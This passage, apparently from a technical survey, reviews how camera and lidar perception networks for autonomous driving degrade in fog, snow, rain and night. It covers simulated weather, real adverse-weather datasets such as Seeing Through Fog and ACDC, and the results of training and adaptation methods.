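| Fog | 47.4 | 64.1 | 34.4 | 67.9 |
| Defocus blur | 49.0 | 60.9 | 53.2 | 58.4 |
| Spatter | 38.9 | 50.4 | 42.7 | 47.3 |
| Camera noise, stronger in dark pixels | 26.9 | 50.2 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| JPEG | 27.2 | 40.2 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
| Frost | 17.3 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 32.6 |
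| Snow | 13.7 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.4 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 5.5 |

All four networks perform very poorly on images with snow, frost or Gaussian noise. Kamann and Rother's explanation is that noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression destroy the texture in an image, while blur and changes to brightness or contrast preserve some of it.

The order of the rows also depends on how strong each corruption is, and nobody matched the severities to one another or to real weather. JPEG quality in the yamle code runs from 25 down to 7, which is very heavy compression. Kamann and Rother's more realistic corruptions are also milder. Xception-71 loses 2.2 points under PSF blur and 17.7 under defocus blur, so defocus blur, the more common test, may exaggerate the blur from an ordinary lens.

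A high score on clean images doesn't guarantee a high score on corrupted ones. GSCNN scores highest of the 12 networks on clean images and in brightness and fog, but lower than MobileNet-V2 in snow, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. PSPNet is 2.1 points behind GSCNN on clean images but 33.5 behind in simulated fog. It also did badly in real fog, scoring 24.0 on Foggy Driving, though one network isn't enough to show that the two tests agree.

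Results for individual classes are much less detailed. Kamann and Rother saw more errors on distant objects in blurred images, where networks overlooked people or labelled them as riders. Networks without atrous convolutions also often missed classes that cover little of the image, particularly far away. Mean scores partly hide such errors because a nearby person covers many more pixels than a distant one.

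## Lidar in real and simulated bad weather, from 2020

The common corruptions alter the pixels of camera images. Lidar fails in different ways, so it needs different simulations. Dense fog, for example, can cut lidar's range to about 25 metres.

### What weather does to a laser pulse

A lidar fires a short infrared pulse and measures the returning light over time. A solid object produces a peak in this signal, and the delay of the peak gives the distance. In clear air, the peak shrinks with the square of the distance, so a car at 60 m returns a quarter as much light as the same car at 30 m. The sensor normally reports one point per pulse, at the highest peak, with an intensity value.

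Fog droplets weaken the object's echo and also send back light of their own. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, write the received power at range $R$ as

$$P_{\text{fog}}(R) = e^{-2\alpha R_0}\,P_{\text{clear}}(R) + P_{\text{droplets}}(R)$$

where $R_0$ is the distance to the object and $\alpha$ sets the density of the fog, like $\beta$ in Foggy Cityscapes. The exponent contains a 2 because the pulse crosses the fog twice. With 150 m visibility ($\alpha = 0.02$), a lidar gets only 14% of its usual echo from an object 50 m away, where a camera still gets 37% of the light. At 100 m, the lidar gets 2%.

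If the echo from the droplets is stronger than the echo from an object, the sensor reports a point in mid-air and misses the object. This happens mostly where nothing solid is nearby. In one real scene, a hill on the left of the road gave strong echoes and almost no false points, while many false points appeared in the open space on the right. Some lidars can report the last echo instead of the strongest, which reduces the number of false points but still leaves many.

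Snowflakes are larger and farther apart, so a pulse may hit several of them or none. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) calculate a flake's echo from the share of the beam it blocks, divided by the square of its distance. Suppose a flake 5 m away blocks 1% of the beam, and an equally reflective car 50 m away receives the other 99%. The flake returns slightly more light than the car ($0.01/5^2 = 0.000400$ against $0.99/50^2 = 0.000396$), so the sensor reports a point at 5 m and none on the car.

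Water on a surface can make lidar points disappear. A wet road acts more like a mirror than a dry one and reflects most of the pulse away from the car. If the remaining echo is weaker than the sensor's noise, the lidar records no point.

### The real recordings

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in winter for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019). They labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog (visibility below 1 km), 1,000 in dense fog (below 100 m) and 4,000 in snow or rain. They also labelled 1,500 frames from a fog chamber, where they could set the visibility to 30, 40 or 50 m. The drives still produced too little bad weather for training, so they trained on clear recordings and kept the rest for testing.

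Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, describe a dataset focused on snow, with 75 drives around Waterloo, Ontario, covering about 20 km on three days. Snow covered the road in 57 of the drives. They graded the snowfall by running DROR, a filter that removes isolated lidar points, on the space around the car and counting the points it removed. A count of 25 to 249 is light snow, and 750 or more is extreme. This grades snow by its effect on the lidar, whereas simulations usually set it in millimetres per hour.

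Its labels are boxes around objects, so they don't show which points are snow. WADS, another winter dataset, labels the snow points and has separate classes for falling snow and snow on the ground, according to *LiSnowNet* (2022), which presents a method for removing snow from scans.

Two other datasets centre on radar, whose millimetre waves pass through fog with little scattering. Sheeny, De Pellegrin and colleagues (2020) recorded RADIATE with a rotating radar in sun, rain, fog, snow and darkness. Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) made K-Radar with a radar that also measures height and speed. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2023) made SemanticSTF by labelling every point in 2,076 lidar scans from Seeing Through Fog. The scans include 694 in snow, 637 in dense fog, 631 in light fog and only 114 in rain.

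| Dataset | Main sensors | Labelled data | Type of label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing Through Fog | Two lidars (64 and 32 beams), stereo, infrared and thermal cameras, radar | About 13,000 frames | 2D and 3D boxes |
| Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions | 32-beam lidar, eight cameras | 7,000 frames | 3D boxes |
| WADS | Lidar | 1,828 scans | One of 22 classes per point |
| RADIATE | Rotating radar, 32-beam lidar, stereo camera | 3 hours, over 200,000 object labels | 2D boxes seen from above |
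| K-Radar | Radar, lidar, cameras | 35,000 frames | 3D boxes |
| SemanticSTF | 64-beam lidar | 2,076 scans | One class per point |

MUSES, a later dataset for panoptic segmentation, also has lidar.

### Lidar and cameras in real fog

Bijelic and colleagues trained the same type of detector separately on each sensor, using only clear recordings. They also tested detectors that combine sensors. These are the AP scores for cars of moderate difficulty:

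| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| AVOD-FPN (camera and lidar) | 58.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive fusion of four sensors | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

The lidar detector lost more than half its score in dense fog but only five points in snow or rain. The camera detector scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, though the fog itself is very unlikely to have helped. Bijelic and colleagues point out that scenes differ between the test sets, and that cars block one another from view less in lighter traffic. Annotators may also have left out cars they couldn't see in the fog. If the foggy scenes were easier, the lidar scores understate how much fog harms detection.

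AVOD-FPN relies on agreement between its two sensors, and in dense fog it did almost as badly as lidar alone. The adaptive fusion method measures how much information each part of each sensor's signal contains and gives less weight to the parts that contain less. It lost only about four points in dense fog, although it too was trained only on clear weather.

### Rain in Kirkland

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *SPG*, tested how rain affects a lidar detector. They trained PointPillars on Waymo's main dataset, which comes from California and Arizona and is over 99% dry, then tested it on Waymo's recordings from Kirkland, where about 98% of the frames are rainy.

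| Test data | Rainy frames | Missing points per frame | Points per vehicle | Vehicle AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main validation set | 0.5% | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Dry Kirkland frames | 0% | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland validation set | 100% | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

The lidar sends out at most 163,800 pulses per frame, and a pulse with no recorded return counts as a missing point. Rain nearly doubled the number of missing points and left the average vehicle with 27% fewer recorded points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to water changing the surfaces of objects.

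Kirkland is also a different city, which could have contributed to the 21.8-point fall. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in vehicle size, which rules out the main problem with moving a detector from Germany to the United States. The dry Kirkland frames are stronger evidence against an effect of the city, because the detector did almost as well on them as on the main dataset. But only 2% of the roughly 19,700 Kirkland frames are dry. That is about 400 frames, as many as two Waymo recordings contain, and a sample that small could come from easy streets and hide such an effect. Rain is still the most likely cause, because the number of missing points changed with the weather and not with the place.

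In the same experiments, Xu and colleagues simulated rain by randomly deleting 17% of the points in the dry training scans, so that they had about as many points as the rainy ones. This raised the Kirkland score only from 34.7 to 35.5. Random deletion thins out the whole scan evenly and doesn't reproduce the irregular holes that real rain leaves.

Their own method, SPG, is a small network that adds points where it predicts part of an object is missing. During training, it hides all the points in a quarter of the occupied blocks of space and learns to fill them in. The original and added points then go to an ordinary detector. SPG raised the score in Kirkland to 41.6, or to 39.2 without the hiding step. Xu and colleagues call this unsupervised domain adaptation, but it is domain generalization, because the network never trains on Kirkland data.

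Most of SPG's gain wasn't specific to rain. It added 6.9 points in Kirkland and 5.2 on the main dataset, so the gap between them narrowed only from 22.6 to 20.9 points. Detecting pedestrians remained a bigger problem. The stronger detector PV-RCNN scored 65.3 for them on the main dataset but only 24.5 in Kirkland, which SPG raised to 30.8.

### Adding fog to clear scans

The fog simulation of 2021 applies the formula above to every point of a clear scan:

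1. Multiply the point's intensity by $e^{-2\alpha R_0}$.
2. Calculate the droplets' echo at 10 cm steps along the beam, as far as the object.
3. If the strongest droplet echo exceeds the weakened echo of the object, move the point to that distance, multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 2.
4. Otherwise leave the point in place with its lower intensity.

The random factor stops the false points from forming a perfect circle around the car. The procedure moves or dims points but never deletes them, so it can't reproduce pulses that return nothing. It also uses the same fog density everywhere.

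Hahner and colleagues gave all objects the same reflectivity and chose its value to match the intensities in real fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. The test data come from the same dataset, so the simulation isn't completely independent of them.

Intensity is difficult to simulate because the Velodyne lidar adjusts its gain in a way that isn't public. Some networks may perform better without it. When Sanchez and colleagues left reflectivity out of the input of SPVCNN, one of their six segmentation networks, its score on the Chinese campus dataset rose from 36.9 to 45.4. Its score on its original dataset fell only from 63.8 to 62.3.

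For the fog experiments, Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes from Seeing Through Fog, with and without simulated fog. They drew the fog density for each training example at random from six values, from no fog to 50 m visibility. The tests used 946 scenes in real light fog and 786 in real dense fog. These are the AP scores for cars of moderate difficulty:

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Dense fog, after training on simulated fog |
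| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 70.1 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

Real dense fog lowered the detectors' scores by 31 to 39 points, and training on simulated fog recovered 1.0 to 4.6 points, or 3% to 13% of the loss. No detector was trained on real fog for comparison, so we can't tell how much more better training could recover. Where fog has replaced the lidar points on a car, training can't restore them.

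In light fog, the simulation helped three detectors and slightly harmed two. Scores in clear weather changed by less than a point. In dense fog, pedestrian scores rose by up to 5.1 points for three detectors and fell by 1.0 and 1.3 for the other two. The cyclist scores are unreliable because the dense fog test set has only 28 cyclists.

Training on an earlier, cruder fog simulation, which Bijelic and colleagues had modelled on measurements in a 30 m fog chamber, still gave between 43% and 76% of the gains from the newer one. Hahner and colleagues also tried filtering the real scans, keeping only points that appeared in both the strongest and the last returns, since a point in only one of them is probably noise. This helped even less, raising the score for cars by at most 0.6 points.

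### Adding snow and wet roads

The snow simulation scatters virtual flakes around the car, using more of them at higher snowfall rates. For each beam, it calculates how much each flake blocks, accounting for flakes hidden behind others. It then adds up the echoes and outputs the highest peak. A beam that hits no flakes stays unchanged. An earlier simulation, LISA, instead weakens every point according to its distance, which is closer to how fog behaves.

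A second step simulates a wet road by fitting a plane to the ground, covering it with 0.1 to 1.2 mm of water and recalculating how much of each pulse comes back. It deletes any point whose new intensity is below the sensor's noise level. An analysis of the Seeing Through Fog dataset had shown that wet roads were the main cause of its missing road points.

Hahner and colleagues added simulated snow to one in ten training scans and tested seven detectors on real snow from Seeing Through Fog. They used DROR to separate 1,404 frames with heavy snowfall from 2,512 with light snowfall, and averaged each result over three training runs.

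| Detector (car AP) | Clear | Heavy snow | Trained on simulated snow | Trained on simulated snow and wet roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 39.7 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 45.2 | 39.5 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| CenterPoint | 44.1 | 38.7 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Part-A² | 42.8 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 37.5 |
| PointRCNN | 41.8 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| SECOND | 42.1 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| PointPillars | 38.2 | 30.9 | 32.9 | 31.4 |

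(The last two columns are also scores in real heavy snow.)

In heavy snow, the full simulation raised the detectors' scores by 0.5 to 2.1 points, recovering 7% to 37% of the loss from clear weather. The wet-road step is less convincing, because simulating snow alone did better for four of the seven detectors, and for PointPillars adding wet roads cancelled most of the gain. In light snowfall, the full simulation helped six detectors, by at most 0.7 points.

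These scores are much lower than those in the fog experiments, even in clear weather, largely because the snow experiments use KITTI's usual overlap threshold of 0.7 for cars and the fog experiments use a more lenient 0.5. Subtracting one table from the other therefore doesn't show how fog compares with snow. Bijelic and colleagues scored their lidar-only detector the same way in all conditions, and their results suggest that dense fog is far worse than snow.

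Simulating the right weather also mattered. Training on simulated fog changed the scores in heavy snow by −1.5 to +0.6 points. LISA simulates snow, but it helped only one detector and lowered the scores of five. A beam in snow either hits a flake or doesn't, and detectors evidently learned little that was useful for snow from training data in which all beams were weakened evenly.

Hahner and colleagues also tried cleaning the real scans with DROR before detection. This lowered every detector's score in heavy snow and reduced scores by 2.7 to 4.5 points in clear weather, because the filter also removes valid lidar points from cars and people. Dehazing camera images had a similar problem.

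### Lidar corruption suites

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea of ImageNet-C to lidar and cameras together. It defined 27 corruptions, covering weather, sensor faults, motion, changes to objects and misalignment between sensors. Adding these corruptions to KITTI and nuScenes produced KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

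Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors and found that motion corruptions reduced performance the most. Detectors that combined lidar with cameras were more robust than the others, and camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. The researchers concluded that lidar is indispensable.

Real dense fog gave the opposite ranking of the two sensors. The camera detector of Bijelic and colleagues held steady, while lidar lost more than half its score. The results are only loosely comparable, because camera-only detectors in nuScenes-C have to place boxes in 3D, which requires distance, whereas those in Seeing Through Fog only had to find cars in the image. The corrupted images in nuScenes-C also include faults other than weather. Still, an average over many corruptions can clearly favour the sensor that is less reliable in fog.

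*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers only lidar, and tests segmentation as well as detection. It has three severities of each of eight corruptions: fog, snow, wet ground, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other sensors, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor. The fog, snow and wet ground follow the physical models of Hahner and colleagues. *Robo3D* found that high scores on clean scans didn't guarantee robustness, much as Kamann and Rother had found for images. Its corrupted datasets include its own versions of KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so scores under those names may come from different tests.

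### How close the simulations come, by weather type

| Weather | Loss in real weather | Gain from training on a simulation | What the simulation leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense fog | 31 to 39 points | 1.0 to 4.6 points | Patchy fog, pulses with no return |
| Heavy snow | 5 to 7 points | 0.5 to 2.1 points | Snow lying on the ground or on the sensor |
| Rain in Kirkland | 22 points | 0.8 points | The irregular pattern of missing points |

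Training on the fog and snow simulations improved results in real weather, so the simulations must reproduce some of the real effects. The rain test doesn't represent simulated rain well, because it deletes points at random without modelling any physics. Small gains from training on a simulation don't prove that it is unrealistic, because a detector may be unable to recover what the weather has removed. A better check would be to run the same detector, trained on clear-weather data, on simulated and real fog of equal density and compare its mistakes. Hahner and colleagues used their simulations for training and reported scores on real data only.

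Lying snow is a particularly large omission because it covered the road in three quarters of the Canadian drives, and it changes the shape of the ground and can hide the kerb. The snow simulation still helped with at least one effect that it doesn't model. In a highway scene with snow dust whirling up from the road, PV-RCNN found the car ahead only after training on the simulated snow and wet roads.

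Newer methods for removing snow train directly on real scans. LiSnowNet uses the Canadian dataset and WADS but needs no labels for training. *LIORNet* (2026) trains on WADS and tests on both datasets, as well as on new recordings in conditions from ordinary snow to officially declared heavy snowfall. To address the problem that made DROR harmful, it then corrects points its network wrongly marked as snow, using rules based on the lidar's height and the distance at which it could plausibly detect a flake.

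*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses K-Radar to test how well vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can judge what their sensors observe in real weather. Yan and colleagues labelled each object in about 2,700 frames as fully, partly or not at all observable by camera, lidar and radar. They drew the lidar and radar data as images seen from above so that the models could use it. The models often misjudged how well each sensor could observe an object. They tended to choose cautious actions such as slowing down, but had trouble identifying where the danger was and which path was safe.

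## ACDC, a dataset of four adverse conditions, 2021

Test sets of real images taken in bad conditions were still very small in 2020. Foggy Zurich had 40 labelled images, the Dark Zurich test set had 151, and neither covered rain or snow. Sakaridis and colleagues looked through the 10,000 images in BDD100K that have segmentation labels and found only 1,346 showing fog, night, rain or snow. Their dataset, ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), has 4,006 such images, about 1,000 for each condition.

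The ACDC paper describes the dataset as ten times larger than any competing dataset for fog, night and rain. For night, this is true only when counting just the 87 BDD100K night images that have no obvious labelling mistakes. BDD100K has 345 night images in all, about a third as many as ACDC.

### Driving each route twice

Sakaridis and colleagues recorded in Switzerland with one model of GoPro camera, at 1920 by 1080 pixels. They recorded one condition at a time, so the fog, rain and snow images were taken in daytime. They then drove the same routes in the same direction on clear days and used GPS to pair the images from the two drives.

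Taking the nearest clear image for each bad-weather image doesn't always work. If a route uses the same street twice, the nearest image may face the other way. Suppose a car drives 200 m up a street, turns round and comes back. These invented GPS positions are in metres from the start:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foggy drive | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
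| Clear drive | 5 | 104 | 203 | 98 | 2 |

Foggy image 2 is closest to clear image 4, 2 m away, but the car was already on its way back when clear image 4 was taken. ACDC's matching algorithm avoids this match by requiring that matches never go backwards in time. If foggy image 2 were matched to clear image 4, foggy image 3 would have to be matched to clear image 4 or 5, both at least 102 m away. Matching the images in order gives a total distance of only 16 m.

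To find the smallest total without trying every combination, the algorithm fills in a table of costs

$$C_{ij} = d_{ij} + \min_{k \le j} C_{i-1,k}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between bad-weather position $i$ and clear position $j$. $C_{ij}$ is the lowest possible total for the first $i$ positions if the last of them takes clear position $j$. The algorithm then starts from the cheapest entry in the last row and traces the matches back.

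The 4,006 labelled images are split into 1,600 for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The three sets come from different places, and each covers the four conditions about equally. Using half of the images for testing makes the test scores steadier but leaves only about 400 training images per condition. The test labels are private. *ICM* (2026), which presents an adaptation method for bad weather, still uses the same split, so its scores can be compared with those from 2021.

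### Labelling in two rounds

As with Dark Zurich, annotators worked first from the bad-weather image alone, then with help from the matching clear image. In the second round they could also consult the original video. The dataset marks pixels labelled only in that round as invalid regions.

The second round had a limit of 20 minutes per image, out of an average total of 3.3 hours. Sakaridis and colleagues asked the annotators to start with road users and the distant or unclear objects that the weather had affected most.

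| Pixels in ACDC | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled from the bad-weather image alone | 84.9% |
| Labelled with the help of the clear image and video (invalid) | 7.5% |
| Never labelled | 7.5% |

The second round thus labelled about half of the pixels that the first had left unlabelled. Invalid pixels make up 8% of all labelled pixels, compared with about a quarter in Dark Zurich, which contains only night images. The 7.5% of pixels that nobody could label don't count in any score, so ACDC's scores leave out some of the hardest parts of its images.

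In November 2025, Sakaridis and colleagues released a revised version of ACDC that counts the clear images as part of the dataset, for a total of 8,012 images. All 4,006 bad-weather images now have panoptic labels, which separate individual objects, so the dataset also supports object detection. 1,503 of the clear images have panoptic labels too, bringing the number of labelled images to 5,509. The experiments below are from 2021 and use only the bad-weather labels.

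### Clear-weather networks, before and after training on ACDC

HRNet's score of 35.3 on ACDC, against 80.4 on Cityscapes, is an average over very different conditions. This table gives the mIoU of four networks trained on Cityscapes, followed by their mIoU after training on all of ACDC's training images:

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefineNet | 46.4 → 65.7 | 29.0 → 55.5 | 52.6 → 68.7 | 43.3 → 65.9 | 43.7 → 65.3 |
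| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 → 54.5 | 30.1 → 45.3 | 44.5 → 59.3 | 40.2 → 57.1 | 38.0 → 55.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 → 69.1 | 25.0 → 60.9 | 50.0 → 74.1 | 42.0 → 69.6 | 41.6 → 70.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 → 74.7 | 20.6 → 65.3 | 44.8 → 77.7 | 35.1 → 76.3 | 35.3 → 75.0 |

Night is the hardest condition for every network, before and after training on ACDC, and rain is the easiest. Labels from bad weather matter more than the choice of network. DeepLabv2, the weakest network after that training, scored 55.3, higher than any network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained only on other datasets.

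HRNet has the lowest score of the four before training on ACDC and the highest afterwards. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that it had enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes by learning details peculiar to those images. When they trained it on both datasets together to check, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so a single network can handle both. The small gain on Cityscapes may not be due to the bad weather, since 1,600 extra labelled street images of any kind could have helped.

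### Why most adaptation methods failed

Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight unsupervised adaptation methods on DeepLabv2, and most failed to improve on its source-only score of 38.0. For example, BDL scored 37.7, MRNet 36.1 and AdaptSegNet 33.4. CLAN raised the score slightly, to 39.0, and only FDA raised it much, to 45.7.

Training DeepLabv2 on 100 labelled ACDC images gave a score of 47.1, higher than all eight methods. Labelling those images takes about 330 hours, at 3.3 hours each. Another 100 images raised the score only to 49.3, and all 1,600 raised it to 55.3, so the first 100 labels helped the most by far.

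These adaptation methods had done well at adapting from computer-rendered streets to Cityscapes, but their ranking on that task was a poor guide to their ranking on ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues ran each method with its default settings, which earlier researchers had chosen for rendered images, so some methods might have done better with tuning. However, a developer with no labels from the new conditions would have had trouble tuning them.

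The methods did somewhat better when adapting to one condition at a time:

| DeepLabv2 | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source-only | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| FDA | 39.5 | 37.1 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| BDL | 37.7 | 33.8 | 49.7 | 36.4 |
| AdaptSegNet | 31.8 | 29.7 | 49.0 | 35.3 |
| CLAN | 39.0 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 37.7 |
| Oracle for that condition | 52.2 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
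| Share of gap closed by FDA | 32% | 46% | 67% | 40% |

FDA is the only method that helped in snow. The others did poorly on the sky class, where the source-only network scored 49.9, AdaptSegNet 4.5 and CLAN 0.9. CLAN's 49-point loss on sky lowers its mIoU over 19 classes by 2.6 points, which accounts for its whole deficit in snow. In rain, however, AdaptSegNet raised the sky score from 82.0 to 93.1.

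AdaptSegNet, CLAN and BDL all use a discriminator, like the method that Chen and colleagues tried in Rome and Tokyo. In *Condition-Invariant Semantic Segmentation*, Sakaridis, Bruggemann and colleagues (2023) blame these methods' shortcomings on the discriminator comparing a snowy Swiss street with a different street in clear weather, so that it can't separate the effect of the snow from the difference in what the two streets contain.

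FDA, or Fourier domain adaptation, changes the weather's appearance while keeping the scene. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry overall brightness and colour to fine ones that carry edges. Each pattern has an amplitude $A$ (its strength) and a phase $P$ (its position). To give a Cityscapes image $s$ the look of an ACDC image $t$, FDA computes

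$$I_{s \to t} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M A_t + (1-M)A_s,\; P_s\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the patterns back into an image and $M$ is 1 for the coarsest patterns and 0 for the rest. The result shows the German street with roughly the brightness and colour of the Swiss one. The German labels still fit, so the segmentation network can train on it in the normal way.

This is a very crude way to simulate weather. It has no fog that thickens with distance and no falling snow, and it needs no training. It still beat seven more elaborate methods, which suggests that brightness and colour were a large part of the problem.

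Sakaridis and colleagues also used MGCDA, their method for Dark Zurich, to test whether ACDC's paired clear images help adaptation. MGCDA raised RefineNet's score from 43.7 to 48.7. That is higher than FDA's 45.7, but RefineNet is a stronger network to begin with, and MGCDA closed only 23% of the gap to its oracle, compared with 45% for FDA.

### Which classes failed in which weather

Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ network on each condition and compared the class scores. In the table, the score before each arrow is for the network trained on Cityscapes, and the score after it is for the network trained on that condition.

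| Class (IoU) | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 82.3 → 93.8 | 73.0 → 94.7 | 74.4 → 92.8 | 73.9 → 91.9 |
| Sidewalk | 57.6 → 77.4 | 20.8 → 75.9 | 29.8 → 77.4 | 32.6 → 70.9 |
| Open terrain | 44.1 → 74.6 | 16.1 → 30.3 | 32.8 → 50.8 | 4.1 → 47.0 |
| Building | 61.5 → 88.8 | 50.4 → 85.0 | 82.3 → 93.9 | 71.3 → 90.1 |
| Sky | 90.0 → 98.2 | 6.6 → 84.2 | 97.2 → 98.6 | 87.0 → 97.6 |
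| Traffic sign | 54.5 → 71.7 | 23.0 → 54.4 | 55.6 → 75.9 | 54.4 → 74.5 |
| Person | 9.6 → 53.5 | 19.2 → 67.4 | 36.7 → 70.8 | 25.1 → 78.2 |
| Bicycle | 37.5 → 40.1 | 13.7 → 49.8 | 40.0 → 66.1 | 31.2 → 69.4 |

After training, road and sidewalk have their lowest scores in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues explain that snow cover makes the two look alike, so the network confuses them. Sidewalk scores at least five points lower in snow than in any other condition, while the difference for road is very small.

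The Cityscapes-trained HRNet did even worse on sidewalks in rain and at night than in snow, scoring only 6.7 in rain, so snow cover can't be the main reason it misses them.

Lying snow lowers scores most on open terrain, such as grass. None of the five Cityscapes-trained networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested scored above 4.1 on such terrain in snow, and HRNet scored zero. The simulated snow in the common corruptions adds flakes and lightens the image but leaves the grass green, so it wouldn't produce this failure.

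At night, those five networks scored between 0.1 and 6.6 on sky. Each missed sky pixel counts as a false positive for the class the network chose instead, which probably explains part of the low night scores for buildings. Training on about 400 night images raised DeepLabv3+'s sky score to 84.2, so dark sky is fairly easy to learn. Traffic signs remained difficult, with a score of 54.4, compared with more than 70 in the other conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues point out that signs, buildings, vegetation and sky usually appear dark or poorly lit at night.

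People, riders and bicycles scored lowest in fog after training. Sakaridis and colleagues say the likely reason is that fog reduces the contrast of distant objects, which already cover few pixels. Bicycle scores hardly improved with training. Even HRNet, the best network overall, scored 38.9 on bicycles in fog and 71.3 in rain after training on all of ACDC. Either fog removes the information needed to recognize bicycles, or the foggy images contain too few bicycles for a reliable score.

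Rare classes can also distort the comparison between conditions. After training, DeepLabv3+ scored 8.3 on trucks at night and between 61.7 and 69.3 in the other conditions. Its overall score was 59.2 at night and 73.5 in rain, and trucks alone account for about three points of that 14-point gap.

### Training in one condition, testing in another

Sakaridis and colleagues also tested each of these specialised DeepLabv3+ networks on the three conditions it hadn't trained on:

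| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Networks transfer about equally well in both directions between the three daytime conditions. For example, a network trained on fog scored 59.1 in snow, and one trained on snow scored 59.2 in fog. But the night-trained network averaged 54.6 on the daytime conditions, while the networks trained on those conditions averaged only 41.6 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues take this as a sign that what a network learns at night generalises better than what it learns in other conditions.

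Much of the difference may come from the difficulty of the night images. Even the network trained on them scored only 59.2 on night images, while the other three scored between 68.7 and 73.5 on their own conditions. A fairer measure is how far each network falls short of the one trained on the condition being tested. The fog, rain and snow networks fell short by an average of 17.6 points at night, and the night network fell short by a similar average, 16.3 points, in the other conditions.

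The columns of the table are more useful to a developer choosing training data. In fog, the network trained on night images does worse than those trained on rain and snow. In rain and in snow, it also comes last among the three networks trained on a different condition. Night images carry over to the other conditions better than images of those conditions carry over to night, but they aren't the best preparation for any of them.

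A single network trained on all four conditions generally did better than four networks trained on one condition each. For HRNet, the single network scored 75.0 on the whole test set, against 70.9 when each image was given to the network trained on its condition. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that the networks are large enough to learn all the conditions at once. A simpler explanation may be that the single network had four times as many training images as each of the others.

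### Average uncertainty-aware IoU

ACDC also tests whether a network can identify the parts of an image that it can't read, using the uncertainty-aware IoU introduced with Dark Zurich. That score depends on the confidence threshold below which a pixel is declared invalid. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore compute it at many thresholds from 0 to 1 and take the mean, called average uncertainty-aware IoU (AUIoU). If the confidence is always 1, no pixel is declared invalid and the AUIoU equals the ordinary IoU.

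They compared three sources of confidence. One is a constant 1. Another is the probability that the network gives to its chosen class, which is the usual stand-in for confidence. The third is a perfect answer taken from the annotators' own invalid masks. These are the results for DeepLabv3+:

| Source of confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
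| Network's own probability | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Annotators' masks | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

Using the network's own probability as its confidence was worse than assuming full confidence everywhere. Of the other two networks in this test, RefineNet also did worse in every condition, and DeepLabv2 improved only at night, by 0.5 points. Sakaridis and colleagues also used ACDC's invalid masks to train a network with a second output for spotting unreadable pixels, but its AUIoU was 52.0, against 53.0 for the same network with constant confidence.

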